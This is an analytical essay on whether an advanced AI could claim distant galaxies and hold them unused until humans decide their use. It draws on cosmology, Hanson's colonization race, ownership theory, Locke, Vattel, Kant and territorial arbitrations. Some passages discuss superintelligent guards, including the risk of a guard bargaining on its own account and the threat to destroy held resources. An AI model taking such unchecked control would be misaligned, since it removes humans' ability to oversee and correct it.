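# Securing cosmic resources without using them: reserves, dormancy and claims held for later human decision

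## Distant resources and the case for securing them before deciding on their use

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy beyond Earth, especially the stars and galaxies that spacecraft from Earth could still reach. Some writers on the long-term future propose that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should secure a large share of these resources early, leave them unused, and let humans decide later what to do with them. Securing a resource here means gaining the lasting ability to keep others from taking or altering it. Using it means consuming or transforming it for some purpose other than keeping it available. A reserve is a region that someone has secured and holds unused for a later decision.

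The proposal starts from two physical claims. The amount within reach is finite and shrinking, and getting to it may be cheap.

### What lies within reach

The expansion of space is speeding up. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies, because the gap ahead of it grows faster than light can close it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years in today's distances. The region within that limit, the reachable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. We can see much further, and more than 95% of the galaxies now in view are already beyond any influence from Earth.

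Each year the radius of the reachable universe shrinks by about one light year, and about three galaxies become permanently unreachable, roughly one part in 5 billion of the total. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, a hundred million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After some 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain reachable, the 55 galaxies (including ours) that gravity holds together. Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers "Not really". Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster, or success that much more likely.

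The amount of matter a craft can reach depends far more on its speed than on its date of departure. A craft that maintains a fraction *f* of the speed of light gets *f* times as far as light does, so it can reach only *f*³ of the volume that light can. At a tenth of light speed, it can reach a thousandth of the matter.

The limit applies to messages as well as ships. If people on Earth settle a question a billion years from now, their signal cannot reach galaxies that have crossed the edge by then, even if a probe is already there. A probe that leaves today can report home only from within about 8.2 billion light years, half the radius of the reachable region.

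All these figures assume that dark energy, the unexplained component of the universe that accelerates its expansion, keeps a constant density. This corresponds to *w* = −1, where *w* is dark energy's pressure divided by its energy density. When Ord wrote, the best estimates put *w* within about 10% of that value. A value somewhat above −1 would change little, but if *w* were above −1/3, the finite limit would disappear. If *w* were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, leaving much less time for any plan that involves waiting.

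### The cost of sending probes everywhere

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated what it would take to launch a probe at every galaxy within range. Nobody can build such a probe today, so they relied on exploratory engineering, which means working out which machines known physics permits and future builders could plausibly make. They made two large assumptions: that humans will eventually be able to copy, under their own control, anything that nature does, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can do.

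The first assumption allows for a self-replicating probe, a small craft that builds copies of itself and an industrial base from local material. An acorn, which can weigh a gram, already does something similar, using sunlight to turn soil and air into a large structure that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg settled on a payload of 30 grams, including the AI and manipulator arms. They kept 500 tons, the weight of a cautious design from 1980, as an upper bound.

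The power comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors that orbits the Sun and is built from material mined on Mercury. Machines on the planet start with one square kilometre of solar panels, launch material into orbit and turn it into collectors, which beam back power for more mining. On the paper's assumptions, the machines use up the whole planet in about 31 years. Fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, then fire the probes, so each probe has to carry only the fuel it needs to stop. The table gives the results for four ways of braking. The times show how long the swarm would need to power the launches if it did nothing else and turned a third of the Sun's output into usable power.

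| Braking | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reached | Time, 30-gram payload | Time, 500-ton payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None, expansion of space only | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

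The famous six hours is therefore the worst case for a very light payload. The heavy payload multiplies the bill by about 17 million, so the result depends heavily on how small a working replicator can be. (The galaxy counts fall short of Ord's 20 billion partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, and partly because their probes coast and lose speed as space expands.)

Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest points of their design. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a trillionth of a kilogram hits with roughly the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is *R* = exp(*dAρ*), where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the density of dangerous grains. They estimate that the fastest probes would need about 31 per galaxy, which they round up to 40. Because *R* grows exponentially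 with dust density, ten times as much dust would raise that number to roughly 700 trillion. The slower probes would need fewer than two per galaxy on the original estimate and, by the same formula, at most about a thousand with ten times the dust. A plan to reach the most galaxies with few resources is therefore more sensitive to errors in the dust estimate than a slower programme that reaches fewer.

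The philosopher William MacAskill gives a similar figure, minutes or hours of solar output, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. He adds that the craft could carry an AI and tiny general-purpose robots, build an industrial base on arrival, and put up radio telescopes to receive further instructions. People could therefore launch the craft before deciding the purpose of the voyage.

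### Reasons to wait before choosing

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many possible human lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies around our own. Each second of delay forgoes about 10²⁹ lives if minds can run on computers, and more than 10¹³ if only biological humans count. Bostrom still concluded that making settlement more likely matters more than making it happen sooner. Because galaxies last for billions of years, raising the chance that settlement ever happens by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. That ranking holds for someone who wants the largest total of worthwhile lives. Someone who cares only about people who exist now, or will exist anyway, also has to consider speed, since those people may die before settlement happens.

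As the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes, later authors often use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from failed or flawed expansion, rather than the loss from delay. The reserve proposal mainly addresses this later concern. Claiming resources early is meant to guard against failed expansion, and deciding on their use later is meant to guard against using them badly. The proposal does much less about the delay that Bostrom originally objected to, because the stars in a claimed but unused galaxy keep burning without benefiting anyone.

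The benefit of waiting is option value, the value of keeping a choice open while one may still learn something relevant to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a galaxy has two possible uses, one worth 100 and the other 40, and nobody yet knows which is which. Choosing now yields 70 on average, while waiting until somebody finds out yields 100 if the galaxy is still available. If the probability of losing it in the meantime is *p*, waiting yields 100(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 70 if *p* is below 30%. Securing the galaxy is supposed to reduce *p* without choosing a use.

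Lock-in is the counterpart of option value. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the standard definition. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if, before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run, and afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, a contest that settles which of two powers will dominate the world can count as lock-in even though either power would go on to change its laws many times. MacAskill prefers the broader phrase "persistent path-dependence", partly because people often picture lock-in as a state nobody can leave, while some of the worrying cases involve rulers who could change course but never do.

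Space settlement is one candidate for such an event. Forethought points out that if star systems are defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than seizing it, whoever gets them first can keep them indefinitely. Some might change hands through trade or gifts, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

This reasoning motivates the idea of a long reflection, a period in which humanity, having reduced the risk of destroying itself to an acceptable level, works out what is of value before doing anything irreversible with the universe. According to EA Forum's *Long reflection*, Ord suggests it should last centuries or more, others say tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill has tentatively suggested a million. The recession of galaxies doesn't rule out any of these lengths, since waiting even a million years would put only about one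 galaxy in 5,000 out of reach.

Critics object more convincingly that making humanity safe for that long would itself require large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and the alteration of human minds, which are the decisions people were supposed to reflect on first. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an online essay, argues that humans are flawed in many ways, not merely short of time to think, and that fixing these flaws would be a long process with no guarantee of success.

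### The argument in five premises

Put together, these ideas give an argument for a reserve held by an AI:

1. Cosmic resources that nobody secures recede out of reach, or others may take them.
2. What humans can choose later depends on having those resources.
3. Humans are not ready to choose now.
4. It is possible to secure resources without using them.
5. An AI can hold resources without deciding what they are for.

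Therefore an AI should secure cosmic resources now and leave their use to humans.

The conclusion is about what should be done, and it follows from the premises only if one adds the value judgement that keeping the choice open for humans is worth what must be given up for it. People who accept all five premises can still disagree about that judgement. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), for instance, treats keeping options open as a goal and suggests delaying widespread settlement as a way to achieve it.

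Premise 1 is empirical and covers two threats, the recession of galaxies and rivals. On Ord's numbers, the recession leaves millions of years to spare, so the word "now" in the conclusion rests almost entirely on the threat from rivals. That threat depends on whether other civilizations exist and on what people on Earth do to one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they list races to grab resources beyond Earth among the results.

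Premise 2 is mostly conceptual, since nobody can allocate resources they cannot reach. It also depends on the empirical question of how much distant resources would add to what humans would have anyway. Forethought believes that almost everything anyone will ever use lies outside the solar system.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim that depends on a moral standard, because "ready" means ready to choose well. MacAskill counts the use of space resources among the questions that people currently lack the wisdom to settle. Faster technological progress makes this worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which discoveries arrive on schedule but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, which leaves far less time to think about them.

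Whether resources can be secured without being used, as Premise 4 requires, depends first on what "securing" and "using" mean, and then on how much material and energy a holder must consume. The literature on probes already included this possibility. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a civilisation that has no wish to exploit the universe but fills it with "police probes" so that no breakaway group or rival can get there first. The probes stay unobtrusively in place and prevent unauthorised changes.

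Premise 5 is both empirical and conceptual. On the empirical side, Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals without error and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. One such goal could be a mandate to hold resources for humans. The conceptual question is whether a holder can carry out that mandate without making some of the decisions it is meant to leave to humans, for example by choosing which regions to take, what to keep out of them and which humans to listen to.

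## What counts as securing and what counts as using

Premise 4 is that someone can secure resources without using them. It is easier to judge if we separate five things a holder might do with a distant region: reach it, exclude others from it, preserve it, use it and allocate it.

To reach a region is to get something there that still works on arrival. To exclude others is to keep them out, which a holder who has secured the region can do indefinitely. To preserve a resource is to keep it from running down, which may require changing it. Use has the meaning given earlier, so it doesn't include whatever a holder consumes to keep the resource available. To allocate a resource is to decide who may use it, or for what.

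Each of these can happen without the next. Apollo crews reached the Moon's surface six times and excluded nobody from it. A guard (an autonomous system that watches a region and keeps others out) could exclude every visitor from a star without preserving the star's fuel, which would keep burning. A seed vault preserves seeds that nobody plants. A probe might melt down and use an asteroid just because it got there first, although nobody had decided what asteroids were for. The order can also change, since people could allocate the galaxies by lottery before launching any probes. Under the reserve proposal, an AI would reach resources, exclude others from them, perhaps preserve them, and leave their use and allocation to humans.

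### Three readings of "without using"

"Without using" could mean that the holder consumes nothing, alters nothing, or draws no benefit. A forest owner can meet any of these conditions while failing another. An owner who stays away and lets fallen timber rot has not altered the forest, but the timber is gone. An owner who cuts firebreaks and stacks the wood for later has changed the forest but preserved the supply of wood. An owner who borrows money against the forest has gained from it, even though every tree is still standing.

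For stars, consuming and altering are very different. A holder who leaves a Sun-like star alone alters nothing, but the star still radiates away 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes the opposite policy, in which civilizations expand early, gain power over what they find, and then lie dormant until the universe is colder. Such a civilization would consume very little energy itself, but it might alter a great deal, because it would have reason to suppress natural processes that waste what it is saving.

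The definition of "use" given above does not exactly match any of the three readings. It allows a holder to consume what upkeep requires and to make the changes that preservation requires, and it does not count as use any advantage that comes from merely holding the resource. The most serious objection to Premise 4 arises from this last exclusion.

### The minimal claim and its cost

A minimal claim is the smallest set of powers over a region that keeps later decisions about it possible. The holder must be able to detect and stop arrivals, repair itself, receive and authenticate instructions, and hand over the region. It doesn't need the power to settle, divide or sell the region, or to use it as collateral.

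Whether a holder needs the power to preserve a star's fuel depends on how long the wait is. A Sun-like star shines for roughly 10 billion years, so a million years of reflection uses up about one part in 10,000 of its lifetime. The most massive stars live only a few million years, so a holder who wants to keep their fuel would have to act much sooner.

A guard with a narrow remit can still need great power. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI that would only protect property rights and stop anyone from destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. To do this, the AI would have to keep an unbeatable advantage over everyone in its colony, monitor the build-up of industry and the creation of new AIs, and stop any departing probe that lacked a copy of the AI. The guard of an empty reserve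 would have no colonists to watch, but it would need the same kind of local superiority if a well-equipped rival arrived.

In energy, the routine cost of a guard is tiny. Suppose it runs on one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Its share of a Sun-like star's output is

10⁹ W ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁶ W) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸,

or about 3 parts in 10¹⁸. One second of the star's light would supply the guard for 12 billion years, which is longer than the star will shine. If the gigawatt is too low by a factor of a million, the share is still below 3 parts in a trillion. Material is cheap too. A rocky asteroid one kilometre across has a mass of about 10¹² kilograms, roughly one part in 2 billion of our own asteroid belt. These figures cover watching and upkeep. Fighting off an invader could cost far more, and the launch draws on the home system.

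Even a minimal claim, then, consumes and alters something. Whether that matters depends on what later decision-makers might want. If they want energy, matter or room to live, a loss of 3 parts in 10¹⁸ takes away none of their options. But if they decide that some galaxies should have stayed free of any artefact, a single machine in each has already made that impossible, however little power it uses.

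### Four test cases

Someone could register a galaxy in an office on Earth and send nothing there. This claim on paper would consume and alter nothing, but it would also secure nothing. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré, in a 1961 essay that the University of Delhi's *Jurisprudence-II* (2020) reprints in shortened form, distinguishes having a thing from having a right to it. On Earth, courts and police can turn the right into actual control. According to the same reader's chapter on possession, people still possess the furniture in their house while they are away and not using it. They do so because a legal system protects their possession. A claim registered on Earth has no such enforcement in another galaxy, even if it is legally valid.

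A probe takes an asteroid apart and builds a telescope from it. If the telescope exists to look for intruders and listen for orders, the probe has spent the asteroid on keeping the region available, which by definition doesn't count as using the asteroid. If the telescope does astronomy for the probe's makers, the probe has used the asteroid. The same telescope could do both, so the classification depends on its purpose, which an outside observer may find hard to check. Looking at a galaxy takes nothing from it, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* cites the old English rule that nobody can trespass merely by looking. A holder can therefore gain knowledge from a reserve without consuming any more of it. But unless the telescope comes with some means of stopping an intruder, the probe has only reached the region, not secured it.

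A caretaker could make a star last longer by removing some of its gas and storing it, because lighter stars burn more slowly. This is preservation by definition, whatever its scale, but it also changes the star enormously. A planet that depended on the star's former brightness would freeze, and anyone who later wanted the original star would be too late. A mandate (the instructions that set out what an AI holder may do) could therefore forbid all use and still permit irreversible changes. This kind of work belongs in a minimal claim only where leaving the star alone would close off more options than changing it.

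A fleet that occupies only the border comes closest to securing a region without touching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* explains that "possessing" land is a term of art for occupying it. The fleet doesn't occupy the interior, but it still secures that space if it can stop everyone at the edge. One weakness is that the fleet has no control over anyone who arises inside, a problem that Sandberg and colleagues treat separately from invasion by rivals at the edge. Another is that the ships need resources. If they mine stars just outside the border, the reserve stays intact only because the fleet consumes those stars instead.

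### Whether exclusion is already a use

A landowner who fences off a field and never enters it can still profit from it, because neighbours have to offer something to cross it and a bank may lend against the title. Someone who held ten thousand untouched galaxies could benefit in similar ways, and would have far more to offer or withhold. If such advantages count as use, nobody can secure a resource without using it, even if guarding it takes very little energy.

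Honoré's essay lets us test this objection piece by piece, because it breaks full ownership into eleven "incidents", the rights, duties and other features that normally go with owning a thing. The last column of the table applies his list to a guard with a minimal claim.

| Incident | Meaning | Does the guard need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | Exclusive physical control | Yes |
| Right to use | Personal use and enjoyment | No |
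| Right to manage | Deciding how and by whom the thing is used | Only to refuse entry |
| Right to the income | Fruits, rents and profits | No |
| Right to the capital | Selling, consuming, wasting or destroying the thing | No |
| Right to security | Immunity from losing the thing against one's will | Yes, until handover |
| Transmissibility | Passing the interest on to successors | Only to those the mandate names |
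| Absence of term | No fixed end to the interest | No, the claim ends at handover |
| Prohibition of harmful use | A duty not to harm others with the thing | Yes, as a limit |
| Liability to execution | Creditors can take the thing for unpaid debts | No |
| Residuary character | Rights return to the owner when lesser interests end | No, this belongs to the later decision-makers |

The worry about credit is fairly easy to answer from the list. Honoré observes that credit would grow less without liability to execution, since lenders rely on being able to take a debtor's property. If the guard can't pledge a galaxy and no creditor can seize it, the galaxy is worthless as collateral.

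Bargaining power is harder to remove, because it comes from the right to manage, which Honoré counts among the bases of "economic and political power". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this right is hard to separate from the right to exclude. An owner who can keep people out can normally also let them in. Setting conditions for entry is a way of managing the property, and if one condition is payment, the owner also receives income. A guard that can let others in therefore seems to have most of what an owner has.

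But a mandate can forbid those steps. According to the encyclopedia, law and custom can readily allow some powers of transfer and prohibit others. When an owner places land in trust for someone else's benefit, the power to let it lie idle on a whim may even disappear, since neither the trustee nor the beneficiary has it. The article *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’* recasts Honoré's incidents as rights, privileges, powers and immunities, which helps distinguish two kinds of restriction. If a trustee has a duty not to sell, a sale is wrong but might still go through, whereas if the trustee has no power to sell, an attempted sale has no legal effect.

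The second restriction is the better one for a reserve, but it takes a court to void a forbidden sale, and courts cannot reach a distant guard. The guard will always be physically able to stand aside for a visitor who offers it something, so its makers have to build the restriction into the AI itself. Forethought makes a similar point about its nightwatchmen, and would probably oppose them without strong guarantees that they would enforce only their narrow code.

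The guarantee also has to convince outsiders. Rivals who believe the guard might make a deal will court it or defer to it, which gives it influence even if it never intends to deal. Only a restriction they can verify removes their reason to court or defer to it. The mandate also binds only the AI, not the humans for whom it holds the region. Those humans could use their future holdings to gain advantages now, for example by promising a share of a galaxy in return for support. A rule against drawing benefits from the reserve would have to cover such promises.

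The claim that the guard doesn't need the right to the capital faces a further difficulty. Becker, in *Property Rights*, argues that this right is the only item on the list that seems able to define a kind of ownership on its own, which suggests that a guard without it is a custodian rather than an owner. But Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumes that holders can keep what they claim partly because they can threaten a scorched-earth defence, in which the holder dissipates the resources if invaders come and leaves them with a net loss. A guard that relies on this threat must be able and willing to destroy what it is keeping for others, so it would have the most drastic part of the right to the capital. The means of excluding rivals that takes the fewest resources would then conflict with preservation.

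A guard limits the people it keeps out even if it gains nothing itself. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that once technology is mature, matter is the resource that counts, so a humanity confined to a small share of the cosmos would face a limit on its growth even if the AIs in charge treated it well. The essay is about AIs that keep the rest for themselves, but a guard saving the rest for a later decision would impose the same limit for as long as it kept people out. In that sense a reserve does allocate its contents for the time being, by giving them to nobody. The reply about mandates can answer the objection that the holder is using the region, but the reserve would still favor people who can wait over people who can't.

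### Whether claiming consumes what it claims

So far we have assumed that the holder has already arrived. Arriving first may take far more resources than staying, and the economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to think that a race for the stars would use up much of what the racers were competing for.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" to the next one. He assumes that colonies differ in their values and act independently, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so whoever lands first gets the system. Let *R* be the resources a colony has left after building its launchers, *C* the cost of each seed, and *A* the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. The expected number of successful arrivals, while there are still plenty of empty oases, is

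*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*).

Suppose that colonies at the front had *G* = 2, meaning that each produced two successors on average. Some could give up half their successors to gain speed, by launching earlier or building faster seeds, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This can continue until *G* = 1, when each colony at the front produces one successor on average and puts all its surplus into speed and survival. For example, suppose a colony has to launch a trillion ordinary seeds for one to arrive, and the danger per unit of distance is constant. Seeds that faced half that danger would need only a million launches, so it would be worth putting up to a million times the resources into each one.

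Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The kindling is whatever supports rapid growth. Much starlight, stellar mass and interstellar gas might survive because extracting it takes too long to benefit a racer. Hanson was partly trying to explain why the sky looks so unused, so in his model a race could still leave resources for later, though the racers take the most quickly usable material and don't stay to look after the rest.

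Even if there is a race, it may not end this way. A civilization that wants to save what it acquires for some later purpose can send the same probes as a neighbour that cares only about spreading, at nearly the same speed, with an added instruction to wait for orders after the race. That instruction might add a billionth to the designs and star maps a probe has to carry anyway, and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, less than the chance variation in the distances between stars.

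The expansion of space ends the race between probes long before a speed advantage of one part in a trillion could matter. In an endless universe it would eventually matter, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take everything beyond them. Copying errors could in principle produce probes that ignore the instruction to conserve resources, but digital storage with redundant copies and error correction makes such errors far rarer than mutations in living things. The incentive to burn resources also fades as the probes run out of new targets, since a probe in the last reachable galaxy has nowhere left to send anything.

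This argument supports preserving the far galaxies more strongly than the near ones. Until the front has moved on, the patient civilization also has reason to burn whatever makes its probes usefully faster, because otherwise it would lose more territory to its rival. The reserves at the outer edge are therefore the most likely to survive whole, but they are also the first to pass out of range of later instructions from Earth.

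The amount of resources a race consumes depends on the number of stops and on how much speed the extra resources add. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg proposed sending probes to other galaxies in one long flight, which leaves few generations. Sandberg later calculated how fast the probes could travel if a civilization could turn matter entirely into energy. If it makes a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them, they travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Putting half the material into probes gives 87% of light speed, a tenth gives 99.5%, and a hundredth gives 99.995%. Going from a tenth to a hundredth therefore means launching 90% fewer probes to gain about half a percentage point of light speed.

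A close race could still justify that step. When two groups can see each other's plans, Sandberg finds that the one with more resources can send probes to all the same targets slightly faster and take everything, so both have a motive to commit whatever they can get. Dust and heating limit this, because more fuel gives no advantage once both sides have reached the highest speed a probe can survive. A claimant that isn't racing can use much less. By Sandberg's figures, a probe launched at half the speed of light gets 86% further if it stops every billion years to accelerate again, which puts roughly six times the volume within reach. This takes modest resources, since only one probe has to continue from each stop, plus spares to cover losses.

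Nobody knows how closely a real race would resemble Hanson's wildfire. Forethought calls the scale of the waste "pretty unclear", because it depends on how quickly anyone could harvest most of a star's energy and turn it into speed. Hanson's result also depends on nobody enforcing property rights. In his later *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

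This dependence is awkward for the reserve proposal, because rivals are the main reason to claim galaxies early. A claimant without rivals could take its time and leave almost everything intact, but it would have little reason to claim early. Closer rivals strengthen both the case for claiming early and the pressure to burn part of what one claims. An enforceable agreement about who may go where would relieve that pressure, but it would also remove much of the reason to hurry.

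## Whether a claim can be valid when the claimant makes no use of it

A guard can hold a galaxy by force whether or not anyone else accepts its right to be there, but the right still matters for practical and moral reasons. Rivals who accept a claim stay away voluntarily, so the holder needs less power to keep them out. The humans who eventually take over a reserve may also want to know that it wasn't stolen.

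Philosophers and courts have argued for centuries about whether someone can own land while leaving it idle. Many of their arguments connect ownership to use, which is a problem for reserves because nobody uses them.

### Locke on labour and waste

John Locke, in his *Second Treatise* (1689), assumes that God gave the world to humanity in common, and asks how one person can come to own part of it without everybody's consent. He answers that people own their labour, and when they mix it with something unowned, the thing becomes theirs. For example, acorns belong to whoever picks them up, and water to whoever draws it from the fountain. People likewise own as much land as they can till, plant and use the product of.

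Locke sets two limits on what people may claim as property. They must leave "enough, and as good" for others, and they may not take more than they can use before it spoils. If the grass rots on land that someone has fenced, anyone else may take the land.

A guard has clearly worked on the asteroid it digs up for its base, but it has done nothing to the billions of stars around it. Locke says that a hare belongs to the person hunting it, since finding and chasing it already takes work, so perhaps the effort of sending a probe to another galaxy also supports a claim to its stars. But Locke's hunter means to eat the hare, so the comparison may not extend to a guard that leaves the stars unused.

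Locke's rule against spoilage is easier for a reserve to satisfy, because it applies only to things that perish. Under this rule, people may trade plums that would rot in a week for nuts that last a year, and may pile up as much metal or as many diamonds as they like. The size of the holding does not matter, only whether anything in it perishes uselessly. Rock, metal and cold gas would keep in a reserve for a very long time, but starlight is lost as soon as it leaves the star. On this view, a holder could stockpile planets indefinitely but would have a weaker claim to stars it left burning.

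Locke objects to letting venison rot because it takes a neighbour's share. On that reasoning, wasting a galaxy's starlight wrongs nobody if nobody else could reach the galaxy to use it. The objection starts to apply when a rival arrives who would use the light, which is also when the guard would turn the rival away.

The main limit on a claim is then Locke's requirement to leave enough for others. Locke expected holdings to stay small because no one could cultivate everything by their own labour or consume more than a little. Self-replicating probes remove the limit on labour, and a holder that consumes nothing isn't limited by appetite. If a claimant took a tenth of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, latecomers would have little ground for complaint because 18 billion would remain, but taking all of them would violate Locke's requirement.

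Locke also thought people could take things without asking because anyone who had to wait for the consent of all mankind would starve. No one will starve for lack of a distant galaxy while humans decide what to do with it, so this reason doesn't support claiming one without consent.

Locke's remarks on English common land fit a reserve better than his remarks on farms. He says that when a parish or country holds land in common by agreement, nobody may enclose part of it without the others' consent. But the land is the joint property of that parish or country, not of all mankind. By the same logic, a reserve that humans agreed to hold in common would bind only humans.

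### Vattel on empty countries

The Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, in *The Law of Nations, or the Principles of the Law of Nature* (1758), applied similar ideas to whole nations. A nation that finds an uninhabited country may take it, and others usually respect the claim if real possession soon follows. But it may not take far more than it can populate or cultivate. Vattel argued that a nation should take land for the purpose of using it, "and not of hindering others from deriving advantage from it". Sailors had ignored both the monuments that earlier visitors left on empty shores and the pope's 1493 grant to Spain of everything beyond a line west of the Azores.

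A guard's whole job is to hinder others, so this is a direct objection to the reserve. Vattel requires actual settlement or use as well as the ability to settle, so it isn't enough to reply that an AI with self-replicating probes could settle every galaxy it holds. A better reply draws on his reason for the rule. He thought the earth had to feed a growing population, and that idle land kept food from people who needed it. That reason doesn't apply as long as nobody goes short because a galaxy is empty.

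The history of this argument is a reason to be wary of any test based on use. Vattel argued that the "wandering" peoples of America could not own more land than they needed, and that Europeans, crowded at home, could lawfully settle the rest. He still praised the Puritans and William Penn for buying the land they settled. Locke too described American land as waste. People lived and hunted on that land, but the Europeans who wanted it decided what counted as use.

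The same move would be easy to make against a reserve, since its holder admits that it is idle. Probes from Earth could also end up in the Europeans' position, finding a region that looks empty although its holder is dormant or is using it in a way that nobody on Earth would recognise.

### Kant on claims that await a common law

In 1797, Immanuel Kant separated ownership from use. He considered cultivating land only one way of showing that you have taken it, and other ways take less effort. He thought the labour theory mistakenly treated the soil as if it could owe something to the person who worked it. Duties hold between persons, so the question is how my taking a field can oblige you to keep off it.

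Kant argues that my decision alone can't oblige you. Only a common will can do that, through laws that bind everyone and enough force to assure each person that the others will comply. Until such an order exists, people can acquire things only provisionally. Provisional holders may keep others out and may compel those with whom they have disputes to join a shared legal order. In return, they must respect what those others hold, and their special permission to claim things unilaterally lasts only until the others agree to enter that order. Scholars disagree about how much such a claim binds anyone, partly because Kant describes it both as real acquisition and as merely provisional.

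Kant's account suits a reserve far better than Locke's or Vattel's. He allows two neighbouring states to leave a strip of land between them unused, which then belongs to both. His idea of a claim that awaits a common decision is also close to what the reserve's supporters have in mind. But his conditions are demanding. A guard that answered only to Earth, and would never accept a joint ruling with a new arrival, would be asking others to respect a claim on terms it would not accept itself.

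Kant also held that no rule may put usable things permanently beyond anybody's use. A reserve meets this condition while a decision about its use is still possible. It fails the condition if the people who are supposed to decide die out or never agree, and the guard keeps turning everyone away.

One step in Kant's argument is that people have to establish common laws because the Earth is a globe and they can't avoid each other forever. On an infinite plane, he says, they could have scattered and never needed to form a community. The accelerating universe is somewhere between a globe and an infinite plane. Two civilizations that both start today and are more than 33 billion light years apart, twice Ord's limit, could never compete for the same galaxy, so they have no dispute to resolve. Civilizations closer than that may be neighbours in Kant's sense without ever having heard of each other.

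### Three disputes over remote territory

International tribunals have considered this question in disputes over land. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928) concerned an island between the Philippines and what was then the Dutch East Indies. The island was about two miles long, with some 750 inhabitants and little strategic or economic value, according to Gaubatz's *The Island of Palmas*. The United States claimed it through Spain, which had ceded the Philippines in 1898 and whose sailors had probably seen the island in 1526. The old reports mention a sighting but no landing.

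Max Huber, the sole arbitrator, held that a right must keep meeting the conditions of the law as the law develops. Even if seeing an island was enough to own it in the sixteenth century, by the nineteenth the law required effective occupation. Alternatively, discovery might have given Spain an inchoate, or incomplete, title. But Spain had to complete that title by occupying the island within a reasonable period, and there was no evidence that it had. An inchoate title could not prevail against a state that had exercised authority there continuously and peacefully. Huber found that the Netherlands had done so and awarded it the island.

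Huber's reasoning is less favourable to a reserve than the result. He held that sovereignty cannot consist only of keeping other states out. A state that does so must also protect their rights, and those of their citizens, inside its territory, which it can't do if it is never there. He also thought modern law had no place for regions that one state keeps "reserved" for its own influence but no state governs.

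Huber also explained why international law gives so much weight to activity on the ground. Courts within a country can protect property that the owner isn't visibly holding, but no such system stands above states, so states have to show their authority in concrete ways. Any legal system between galaxies would be even weaker than the one between states in 1928, so by Huber's reasoning presence would matter more there.

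A dispute over Clipperton, an uninhabited atoll in the eastern Pacific, ended differently. In November 1858 a French naval lieutenant drew up a declaration of sovereignty aboard a merchant ship about half a mile offshore. The crew surveyed the island, a few men got ashore with difficulty, and the ship left without putting up any sign. The lieutenant informed the French consulate in Honolulu, which told the government of Hawaii and published the declaration in a local newspaper. France then did almost nothing about the island for nearly forty years. In 1897 a French ship found three people there collecting guano for a San Francisco company, and weeks later a Mexican gunboat arrived and raised the Mexican flag.

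France and Mexico agreed to ask the king of Italy to decide, and he ruled 22 years later. Victor Emmanuel III (1931), in *Sentence arbitrale au sujet du différend entre la France et le Mexique*, held that a state must actually take possession of territory, which normally means setting up an organisation there that can enforce its rights. But if a place is completely uninhabited, and is at the state's absolute and undisputed disposal from the moment the state first appears there, possession is complete at that moment. France had never meant to give the island up, so it didn't lose its title through long inactivity. Mexico hadn't known of the French claim, but the king considered the newspaper announcement sufficient publicity.

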